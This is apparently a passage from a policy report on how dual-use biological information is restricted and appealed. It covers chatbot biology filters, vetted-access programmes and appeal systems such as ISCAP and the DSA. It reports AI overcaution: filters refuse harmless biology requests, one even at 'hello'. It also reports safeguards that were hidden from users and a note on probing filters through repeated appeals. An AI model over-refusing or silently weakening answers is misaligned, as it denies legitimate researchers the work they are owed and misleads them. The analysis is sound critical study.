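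Filters are also easy to change. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter, and the model still answered nearly all the harmless prompts. GPT-5.5's rate had fallen from 67% to 52%, and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%. Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed at 95%. Any of the first three could have classified the same question from a scientist differently from one month to the next, under the same model name.

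People review cases that monitoring flags but software cannot resolve. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped several scientists from using Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Gounder (2026) counts five cases in *Anthropic report*. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company shut the work down without being able to determine whether it was legitimate, since research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen.

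Anthropic's decision puts the burden of proof on the user, the reverse of the NSABB's presumption in favour of open communication. This is easier to defend for a handful of alarming cases than as a general rule. The reviewers were judging whole projects instead of single questions, and the potential harm was enormous. But if any of the five was a vaccine project, the decision harmed people who had done nothing wrong. More biological knowledge could not have resolved the reviewers' doubt, which was about the scientists' purpose and not about what Claude had told them.

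### Who signs off

At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group is therefore much like the NSABB, which could advise the government but not overrule it, except that the group's members work for the company whose product they are judging.

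OpenAI consults outside specialists and sometimes commissions tests from other organisations, but in its framework it promises to take account of external experts only "as available and appropriate". The teams behind the process can also change. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written news summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

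Anthropic has given outsiders a more formal role. It publishes Risk Reports explaining why it considers the risks of its models justified, and aims to have independent experts review them. According to its list of policy changes, since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, can request a review and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. This addresses one of the complaints about the NSABB's March 2012 meeting, where the agency that had funded the research also arranged the list of speakers. However, the reviewers examine Anthropic's overall case for safety and do not rule on individual answers. Google DeepMind publishes reports comparing its models with its own framework, and biologists on its staff judge disputed answers.

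It is unclear whether any of the three companies keeps a record of dissent. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. This commitment is useful, but it covers only the case for release. A later reviewer would learn more if the record also included the objections of anyone who advised against release.

A company can also decide at sign-off not to release a model. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. Holding a model back delays its harmless answers as well as its dangerous ones, but it gives the company time to fix the safeguards before relying on them.

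### The dispute over chatbot answers in 2026

In April 2026, outside experts and AI companies disagreed publicly about the same set of chatbot answers. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), by Gabriel Dance, drew on more than a dozen conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. Many came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has long warned about engineered pathogens and has advised Anthropic and OpenAI. He considered some of the answers too dangerous to show even to the reporters.

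Google said its biology experts had examined Esvelt's conversations with an earlier version of Gemini and found that the information was public and not harmful. OpenAI said the example it was asked about did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what someone would need to act. She added that Anthropic deliberately accepted some over-refusal in biology.

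The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who co-wrote BioSecBench-Refusal, thought some of the answers could help skilled biologists plan an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus with a chatbot's help, but he too worried about experienced users.

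Kuhn and Palacios were thinking of experienced scientists who want help with a known agent, a group the companies' thresholds mostly don't cover. In OpenAI's framework, a model that lowers barriers for experts belongs in Tier 1, the lowest, unless it helps them create something new. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic training, and its higher one concerns new weapons. In practice, the safeguards against novices also apply to experts, but a reviewer who asks only whether an answer would help a novice could in good faith call it harmless when Kuhn would not.

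Google's defence that the information was public does not fully cover answers that did more than repeat facts. In one, Gemini ranked several threats to farming by how much damage they could do. That ranking could be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense even if every fact in it was public. Google's defence also uses a different baseline from OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, in which the companies compare models with the tools of 2021 or 2023 rather than with what is online today.

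The accuracy of outputs was also in dispute. A scientist who asked to remain anonymous received a long answer from a Google research tool about a virus that once caused a pandemic. He said the answer contained errors but could still have helped someone significantly. Google said its newest models would refuse that request and other "more serious" ones, so Google and its critic may have disagreed less about this answer than about Esvelt's.

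Experiments could settle part of the argument. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, although they seemed to help with some steps. This only weakly supports the companies' view of novices, because so few people in either group completed the full sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The trial also did not test experienced scientists, Kuhn's and Palacios's main concern, and the companies have since released stronger models.

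Readers could not judge the dispute for themselves, because the newspaper left out the most dangerous details, with good reason, and a spokesperson gave the conclusion of Google's biologists without their reasoning. David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who had sat on the NSABB in 2012, told the newspaper about a chatbot he had tested for its developer in 2025. Its answers had alarmed him so much that he went for a walk to clear his head. The company added some safeguards, which he thought insufficient, but a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company. Nobody outside the company can compare his objection with its reasons, as readers could compare the two sides of the NSABB's vote.

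## Can restricted access settle a disagreement?

Experts who cannot agree on whether to publish a text may still agree to release it only to people who have passed a check of their identity and purpose. In 2012 both sides of the NSABB wanted a system like this, but redaction failed because no agency would run one. Since then the journal *Science* has published a paper along with a working system of this kind, and AI companies have begun to vet biologists before giving them fuller answers.

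### Why a third option helps

The two experts who both put a text's chance of being hazardous at 10% voted differently because they disagreed about how much worse a mistaken release would be than a mistaken refusal. Suppose they could also choose restricted access, which would prevent 90% of the expected harm from open release but still cause 30% of the loss from withholding, since some legitimate readers would not qualify or would not bother to apply. If a mistaken refusal is a loss of 1 unit, the experts' expected losses are as follows.

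| Option | First expert (19 times as bad) | Second expert (four times as bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| Withhold from everyone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Release to checked users | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Both experts now prefer restricted access, although neither has changed their mind about the text or about how bad each mistake would be. But their agreement depends on how well the scheme works. If it caused more than 40% of the loss that withholding would cause, the second expert would go back to favouring open release. If it allowed more than about a third of the harm that open release would cause, the first would go back to favouring withholding.

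A scheme that meets both conditions needs a body to run it for as long as the information stays dangerous. It also needs criteria for who qualifies, a way to check identities, and rules on who pays if an approved user causes harm. Foreign researchers need a way to qualify too, which export-control rules made difficult in 2012.

### The IBBIS arrangement

In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. They worked with four companies that make DNA to order, and tested and improved the software that such companies use to spot orders for dangerous proteins, including proteins redesigned by AI tools. Other scientists would need the data and code to check the work, but an attacker could use them to study the software's weaknesses.

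In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer and one of the paper's authors, described how the team handled this. The team kept the project confidential until the improved software was in wide use, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in a computer program. To decide what to publish, it then consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some urged full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint.

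The team published the paper and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Approved users sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

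Reviewing requests and storing files costs money every year, with no obvious end date. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to support the programme indefinitely, though Horvitz does not give the amount. The arrangement also provides for declassification once the risks subside, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Few university laboratories could pay for such a programme themselves, so a government or foundation would probably have to fund it if journals wanted to use it regularly.

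Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. The circumstances were much easier than in 2012. The authors wanted the restriction and had time to design it, so it didn't have to fit the government's choice between open publication and classification. They could also separate the files containing the dangerous material from the paper. A locked archive would have been less effective for the bird flu papers if, as the Geneva panel thought, scientists could have worked out the missing details.

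The arrangement improves on the complete secrecy of the botulinum case because an approved researcher can look for errors in the work, although the non-disclosure terms may limit how much of the evidence they can publish. Horvitz does not report how many people have applied or how the committee decides when its members disagree.

### Matching answers to credentials

Screening requests is harder for a chatbot than for an archive because a chatbot has to handle each one in seconds. It can usually judge the user's purpose only from what the user writes, and a user can lie. Wybitul (2025) proposed in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that AI companies rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check or a government certificate.

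The company would work with experts to divide a sensitive field into small categories of knowledge. The experts would judge how often people use each category for harmless and harmful purposes, and the company would use those judgments to decide which credential to require. An automated classifier would then check the model's answers. If an answer fell into a restricted category and the user lacked the credential, the system would refuse and tell the user which check to complete. If the classifier was unsure, the system could review the answer before the user saw it.

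| Risk of the category | Credential | What the credential achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Most knowledge stays open to everyone |
| Moderate | Proof of identity, at a one-off cost of about $2 | Deters misuse and leaves a record for investigators |
| High | An existing biosafety certificate | Shows that the user can handle sensitive material responsibly |

Wybitul's argument is most convincing for requests that models already refuse. If a company adds checks only to those requests, no legitimate user is worse off, because anyone who declines the check gets the same refusal as before. Safety need not suffer either, provided the checks stop nearly all attackers. A credential would also help a biologist whose routine request sets off a badly tuned filter, which happened often in tests by Wintermute and colleagues.

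The case is weaker for answers that are currently open. Restricting them could stop someone from combining answers that look harmless individually into something dangerous, but every legitimate user who needs them would have to be checked. Wybitul estimates that this would affect few people. In a dataset of a million anonymised conversations with Claude, topics with keywords related to pathogens made up 0.85%, so even a crude system that demanded credentials for all of them would leave more than 99% of conversations unaffected.

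That average may understate the burden on the people most affected. A virologist might meet the check in most working conversations, while a novelist might never see it. The dataset also covered only Claude's free and Pro plans, so it may have missed many professional biologists who use the model through their employers. The proposal is also untested, and Wybitul acknowledges that nobody has shown how well any of the suggested classifiers would sort answers into risk categories.

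### What AI companies offer biologists

The companies' own programmes are simpler than Wybitul's scheme, in that they mostly vet an organisation once and then loosen the safeguards for its staff. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same model under two names. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved.

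Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked for ordinary users, and the system passed those requests to a less capable model. The company consulted internal and outside experts on an August update. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut these transfers by about 85% in the company's tests, with health questions and teaching benefiting most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology.

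For professionals, Anthropic runs the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published later that month, reported that the company was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants. By November it had expanded the programme.

OpenAI offers restricted access through several routes. It launched its specialised life sciences models in April 2026 for selected business customers (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). In June it opened the updated version, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Two other programmes cover its general models, and OpenAI sets out their terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

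| Programme | Who can qualify | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life sciences professionals and organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing legitimate research to improve health, with strong security and governance | A model built for life sciences research |
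| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose proposed research fits their mission | General models for approved uses, from vaccine development to supervised teaching |
| OpenAI, Special Access Program | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | More detailed answers in dual-use areas, but still nothing associated with weaponisation |

OpenAI's Trusted Access contract shows how a company can handle identity and liability. Applicants must prove who they are, where they work and that they have authority to apply. OpenAI also asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person who monitors access. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting a breach. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion, without a refund.

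The customer must also cover damages that OpenAI owes to third parties if someone uses the customer's access in violation of the terms, unless the customer is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. That gives a laboratory a strong reason to guard its accounts. But no laboratory could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the clause does little to compensate the public in the case that matters most.

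The published figures do not show how well these programmes work. In these documents, neither company reports how many organisations have applied, how many it has turned away, or how often approved users have misused their access. Without the refusal rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the programmes reach most legitimate biologists or only a favoured few.

### Borrowed credentials and excluded researchers

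A credential shows who someone is but not what they intend to do. Staff at the US biodefence laboratory that was apparently the source of the anthrax used in the 2001 attacks would probably have passed any of these checks. An honest scientist can also lend an account to a colleague or have a password stolen.

These risks grow with the number of users. If each approved user independently had a 0.1% chance per year of letting the material reach someone who should not have it, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10% with 100 users and 63% with 1,000. A leak would not necessarily lead to an attack, but a scheme that admits everyone with a good reason cannot also be very secure.

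AI companies have some advantage over archives here. IBBIS cannot take back a file that an approved user has copied, but a company can close an account and limit the damage to the answers already given. It can also look for suspicious patterns. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring. But Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests puts privacy at risk through surveillance and leaks.

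The requirements that make a scheme secure also tend to exclude some researchers. OpenAI's programmes are for organisations, which leaves out independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them. A small university may have nobody to monitor staff for misuse, and its lawyers may reject the liability clause. Some countries do not issue the biosafety certificates that Wybitul has in mind. He suggests that companies approve researchers in those countries by hand until local authorities offer an equivalent, which is sensible but expensive.

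Price is only one barrier to access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers to sponsor access for trusted developers of defences against biological threats. Anthropic has offered 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists around the world, but biologists on that plan still cannot use its strongest models for professional biology. Governments can also restrict access. After the US government lifted export controls on an earlier version of Mythos, Anthropic restored access for "a set of US organizations", so a foreign laboratory could meet every scientific criterion and still have to wait.

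Even people who qualify for access lose time on forms and reviews. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from a US engineering biology consortium, argues for proportionate controls because these tools could matter a great deal for vaccines, agriculture and precision medicine. A two-week wait for approval is a nuisance in a ten-year drug project but could be a serious loss in the first month of an epidemic.

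### Where each tier begins

Experts still have to agree on what belongs in each tier, and how often they must decide depends on what they are sorting. IBBIS has a fixed set of files from one project to sort. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers based on each tool's risk, so experts would classify a tool and revisit the decision when the tool changed. Wybitul's scheme has to sort every answer a chatbot gives. BioTIER's middle set, for verified scientists, gives developers some examples, but it contains only prompts on which reviewers reached a consensus.

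The remaining disagreements are easier to settle when the tiers have a clear order. Suppose that two of nine experts want to publish a text, four want restricted access and three want to withhold it. If the experts at each end prefer restricted access to the opposite extreme, restricted access beats publication by seven to two and withholding by six to three. If the vote offered only publication or withholding, the four who want restricted access would decide the result even though they want neither option.

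Because the middle tier is convenient, reviewers may choose it whenever they disagree and gradually restrict material they would once have published, with each decision looking like a reasonable compromise. If a scheme like IBBIS had existed in 2012, some of the data in Fouchier's paper might have been available only with a committee's approval, even though two-thirds of the NSABB voted to publish it. Microsoft's provision for declassification guards against this gradual loss of access, but someone has to request a review, and the researchers with the most reason to do so may never have seen the material.

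## How can a hazard classification be appealed?

An appeal is a request for someone other than the first decision-maker to review a classification. People seldom have a right to appeal classifications of hazardous information. The NSABB reconsidered the bird flu papers in March 2012 because the NIH asked it to, and the 2026 US research policy gives researchers no appeal. Governments and online platforms hear appeals about other kinds of restricted information, and their records show how often a second reviewer disagrees with the first.

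### The parts of an appeal

The rules have to specify who may appeal and on what grounds. One ground is an error of fact, for example if a filter mistakes a harmless protein for a toxin. Another is new evidence, such as the later finding that existing antisera did neutralise the botulinum toxin whose sequence a journal had withheld. A third is unfair procedure, as in Osterholm's complaint about the choice of speakers in March 2012.

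A difference of opinion alone is a riskier ground for appeal. Suppose two-thirds of qualified experts think a text is too dangerous to release. A panel of three experts chosen at random would vote to release it about 26% of the time, and an author who could try three such panels would have a 59% chance of winning at least once. An appeal system therefore needs to limit repeat attempts or require the appellant to present something new.

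The rules also have to settle who hears the appeal and what they may see. Reviewers who cannot see the disputed text can only check whether the first decision-maker followed the procedure. The rules should set a deadline and specify what happens to the information in the meantime. Keeping it restricted is safer, but then every delay favours the side that wanted to withhold it. Finally, the rules have to settle whether to publish the reasons for the decision.

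### Three working systems

The US Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) hears appeals from people who want the government to declassify documents. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell software makers about security flaws or keep the flaws secret for intelligence and law enforcement. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users complain to an online platform under Article 20 and take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21.

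| | ISCAP | VEP | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | People whose declassification requests failed, and authorised holders of the information | Participating government agencies | Users whose content or account a platform restricted, and people who reported content |
| Grounds | The classification is wrong or out of date | The agency disputes the board's decision | The platform misapplied the law or its own rules |
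| Who hears it | Officials from six parts of government, plus the CIA for its own information | The National Security Council system | Platform staff, or a certified independent body |
| What they see | The classified documents | Classified details of the flaw | The content, if the platform supplies it |
| Time limit | No fixed limit for the panel's decision | A few working days for agencies' first responses | Six months or more to complain; 90 days for an outside decision, or 180 if the case is highly complex |
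| Meanwhile | The information stays classified | The flaw stays secret | The platform's decision stands |
| Published reasons | Outcomes and released documents | Little beyond yearly totals | Complainants receive reasons, and at least one outside body publishes anonymised decisions |

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) often overturns agencies' classification decisions. The Information Security Oversight Office, which provides the panel's staff, reported in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) that the panel decided 33 documents that year. The panel declassified 20 in full and six in part, changing the agency's decision in 79% of cases. The rate was 77% in 2018 and 53% in 2019 (ISCAP, 2019).

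These rates show that officials with security clearances will overrule other officials when they can read the whole document. They don't mean that agencies misclassify most of their secrets. Appellants choose which documents to appeal, and LLRX's *Unlocking History* found that a small group of researchers dominates the process. Many of the documents are also old. One set that the panel released in full in 2024 concerned US involvement in Laos in 1961, and an agency may have been right to classify it then. According to the copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile, a reversal needs a majority of the members present, and the agency then has 60 days to appeal to the President.

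The panel is slow. In 2024, it decided 14 declassification appeals, closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. About 1,200 were waiting, compared with 221 in 2010. At the 2024 rate, the panel would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. Two of the appeals it decided that year had case numbers from 2014 and 2015. A vaccine researcher can't wait a decade for a decision, though a historian perhaps can.

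The VEP resolves disagreements in stages set out in a 2017 White House charter. The agency that submits a flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. If other agencies object and discussion fails, a board of agency representatives tries to reach consensus, and takes a majority vote if it can't. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council system, an option Ehrlich had also raised for dual-use research.

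Each year, the VEP also requires the board to reconsider every flaw it has kept secret. This helps people who could never appeal because they don't know the flaw exists. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which had already been through the process in an earlier year. That suggests the repeat reviews change some decisions, although the government did not reveal how many flaws it kept secret. Software makers and the public have no right to appeal, so only officials from the participating agencies can contest a decision.

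The DSA's procedures handle far more cases. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated a reversal rate of 39% for 45 million complaints to very large platforms in the second half of 2025. Under the text of the act published by the Council of the EU, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms must not rely on software alone.

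Outside appeal bodies have had trouble getting the content they are asked to review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. In 7,378 cases, or 72% of the centre's decisions, the platform did not supply the content and the centre found for the user by default. In the 2,907 cases where it could examine the content, the centre disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Its decisions took 65 days on average.

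Winning an appeal may not change anything, because the outside bodies' decisions are not binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues examined figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where some of them work. TikTok handled the content as the body recommended nearly 90% of the time, but Meta did so only about 13% of the time.

Default rulings would work badly for hazardous information. An outside body can reasonably restore a holiday photograph without seeing it, but it could not responsibly release an answer about a pathogen that way. It would have to uphold the refusal, so a developer that wanted to win would have good reason to withhold the evidence.

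### Fouchier's case in the Dutch courts

The bird flu dispute reached a court in the Netherlands, not the United States. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper but had no direct legal power to stop it. They turned to EU export controls, which cover sensitive technology but exempt fundamental research, and told him he needed an export licence to publish in an American journal.

In April 2012 Fouchier refused to apply for an export licence for his H5N1 study because he did not want to set a precedent. "We simply will never apply for an export permit," he said in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. But he could have faced up to six years in prison, and he eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence and *Science* published the paper. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court to challenge the licence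 requirement.

On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges held that exceptions to the export rules should be read strictly and that scientists had no right to decide whether their own work was basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. The second point is sensible, because a researcher who wants to publish has an interest in the answer, but it leaves open who should decide and how.

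Erasmus appealed, and in mid-2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. The court held that Erasmus had nothing left to contest because it had already received the licence, so the lower court should not have heard the case. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) describes the consequences in an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences.

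The appeal court did not decide whether the work was fundamental research or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence. As far as van der Bruggen knew, neither court had addressed publication in a European journal that people elsewhere can read online. It was also unclear whether a scientist needed a licence to speak at a conference or send an email. The Dutch government believed the litigation had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen thought the common opinion was that researchers still had to apply for a licence.

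A scientist who wants a ruling on whether the state may require permission must now go to court before applying, or wait for a refusal. The first case took about three years, so the scientist would have to choose between getting a ruling and publishing promptly. Most would publish promptly, as Fouchier did, and the legal question would stay open. If officials nearly always grant permission in the end, an appeal that lapses once they do cannot correct a bad rule.

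Even a full ruling would have addressed legal authority, not whether the paper was dangerous. The Academy had recommended a permanent commission that could advise scientists on security questions throughout a project. The government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and therefore not independent.

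### What a refused user can do

None of the routes that Anthropic and OpenAI describe gives a user an independent ruling on whether a refusal was correct. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't clearly provide one either, because its complaint rules apply to platforms that distribute users' content to the public, and a chatbot's answer is usually private.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* tells blocked users that they can rephrase the question, explain their purpose, switch to an older model or send feedback. Researchers can ask the support team about access for vetted users. The page also suggests avoiding biology where an application doesn't need it. These steps may help a user finish a task, but the user never learns whether Anthropic agrees that the filter made a mistake.

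People whose legitimate computer security work is blocked can apply for adjusted safeguards using the form in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, and life scientists can apply for verified access. Neither is quite an appeal, since approval changes what the applicant may see in future but not the classification for everyone else. Rejection can also be final. Under the rules of Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free credits, the company assesses each application for biosecurity risks and treats all judging decisions as "final and binding".

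When OpenAI refuses a request, it sometimes shows the user a message inviting eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access. It also accepts appeals from people whose accounts it has closed. Google lets users mark a Gemini answer as bad, and they can appeal if Google disables their Google account.

Complaints from biologists suggest that these routes often fail people without institutional support. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan described being refused on a personal account. The virologist's university had no institutional account to apply through, and the help centre's bot kept repeating the same instructions. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, another researcher reported being blocked when debugging code and summarising results. In *My Account got deactivated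 for asking a biology question*, a user said that OpenAI had closed their account over one question and then denied their appeal.

These accounts are one-sided, and the third user may have left out something important, but OpenAI's replies do little to help outsiders judge them. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter who had been screening security specialists' CVs quoted a standard rejection stating that OpenAI would consider no further appeals. The recruiter doubted that a person had read the case. Article 20 of the DSA would have required a platform to give a reasoned decision and mention the outside bodies.

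Anthropic's customers have used public bug reports as a substitute for an appeal. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Fable 5 switched to a weaker model at the start of nearly every session, once after he had typed only "hello!". His case appears in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, along with similar reports from other customers. Public complaints can put pressure on a company, but a scientist may be unable to describe a confidential project publicly.

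Users also need to know when a safeguard has affected their answer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden limits on help with developing frontier AI models. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it had hidden them because visible safeguards take longer to make robust against probing, while hidden ones can be narrower and catch fewer innocent users. But a biologist who unknowingly received a weakened answer could not appeal and might rely on it in the laboratory.

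### Experts who object to an answer

An outside expert who thinks a model's answer is too dangerous has even fewer options than a refused user. The expert can send feedback, but neither company's published procedures give the expert a right to a reasoned reply or a second review. Kevin Esvelt took his transcripts to a newspaper, and David Relman could not name the company whose chatbot had alarmed him.

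Under the DSA, someone who reports a post that the platform then leaves up can use the same appeal procedures as someone whose post the platform removed. At Appeals Centre Europe, complaints about posts left up succeeded in 63% of the cases it could examine, compared with 52% for removed content. Most of the complaints about posts left up concerned hate speech, so the figures do not predict how often an AI developer wrongly allows a biology answer. But they show that an appeal system open only to people who want more access would miss many mistakes that reviewers are willing to correct.

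The act also gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that have proved their expertise in detecting illegal content and their independence from the platforms. They must publish a yearly account of what they flagged and what the platform did, and they can lose their status if they submit too many poor reports. A biosecurity institute could meet similar conditions, but the scheme covers only illegal content, and a dangerous answer about a virus may be legal.

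Timing matters more in these appeals because the answer remains available during the review. A developer can block similar answers within hours, which no journal can do with a printed paper. But if the developer blocked them after every objection, one very cautious expert could cut off everyone else's access to answers about a whole field, at least until the review ended.

### Ten thousand flags per million requests

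Developers have a practical reason for not offering everyone a hearing. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, the filter would catch 95 of the 100 hazardous ones and wrongly flag 9,999 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
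| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that they make up 99% of what the filter flags, even though the filter sounds accurate. If every flagged user appealed and a specialist spent ten minutes on each case, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, most of one person's working year. A service with 100 million requests a day would need about 21,000 specialists working eight-hour days.

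In practice, few people would appeal. If 1% of flagged users did, there would be about 100 appeals, and only one would concern a hazardous request. A reviewer could grant every appeal without reading it and be right 99% of the time, so a high success rate would not show that the reviews were careful. But attackers may be more likely to appeal than students. If everyone with a hazardous request appealed, along with 1% of the other flagged users, nearly half of the appeals would concern hazardous requests.

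A developer can follow a defensible rule and still refuse a harmless request. In this example, a flagged request has a 0.94% chance of being hazardous. If a mistaken release is 99 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the threshold for refusing is 1%, as calculated earlier, so the flag alone would not quite justify refusing. If a mistaken release is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1% and the developer should refuse, although almost everyone it refuses has done nothing wrong. A user who proves on appeal that one request was harmless has therefore not shown that the developer should change the rule.

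Sampling reduces the work. If specialists read 400 randomly chosen flags, they would expect to find about four hazardous requests, which is enough for the developer to conclude that the filter is mostly stopping harmless ones. Sampling is much worse at finding hazards that the filter missed. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would have only about a 5% chance of containing any of the five hazardous requests the filter missed. Outside experts who deliberately look for dangerous answers are more likely to find them, so their lack of an appeal route is both unfair and a practical problem.

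Grouping similar appeals works when many refusals have the same cause. If one badly chosen rule about laboratory vocabulary produced 2,000 of the false flags, a single review could fix them all. Anthropic did something like this for Fable 5 in August 2026. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules used to teach its biology filter what to block, described the harmless uses in detail and retrained the filter. Anthropic reported an 85% reduction in false flags for biology. The same reduction in the example above would leave about 1,500 false flags instead of 10,000, which would help far more people than individual hearings could. But Anthropic chose which complaints to act on, and a small group of researchers with an unusual problem could still wait a long time.

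A precedent lets one decision settle later cases of the same kind. Under the DSA's narrow version, a platform may refuse an outside review if a dispute about the same information on the same grounds has already been resolved. Chatbot requests are rarely identical, so a developer would have to decide which differences matter. An attacker could also copy the wording of an approved request and change only the dangerous part. The developer would also have to test each retrained filter on past appeals, or a biologist who won an appeal could have the same request refused again.

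### Reasons that help attackers

Precedents are most useful when people can read the reasons behind them. Eder and colleagues argue that a well-reasoned decision helps users decide whether to continue to court and helps platforms identify which policies or automated thresholds to correct. In biology, however, detailed reasons can point attackers to the dangerous passage, just as published peer reviews can.

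Reviewers can explain much of a decision without revealing hazardous information. The DSA requires platforms to tell users which rule they applied, what facts they relied on, whether software made the decision and how to challenge it. Of these, only the facts are likely to reveal anything dangerous. ISCAP can also release some passages of a document and keep others classified, as it did with a report on military movements in Rwanda described in ISOO's *ISCAP Releases from January 2025* (2025).

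An attacker who submits 50 slightly different requests and appeals every refusal could also gradually work out what the developer allows, even if each decision is a single word. The DSA lets platforms, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. A similar rule would deter careless attackers, but others could get around it by using several accounts and making each appeal look reasonable. Requiring appellants to prove their identity would make this harder, but it would exclude some of the independent researchers who already have the most trouble getting a refusal reviewed.
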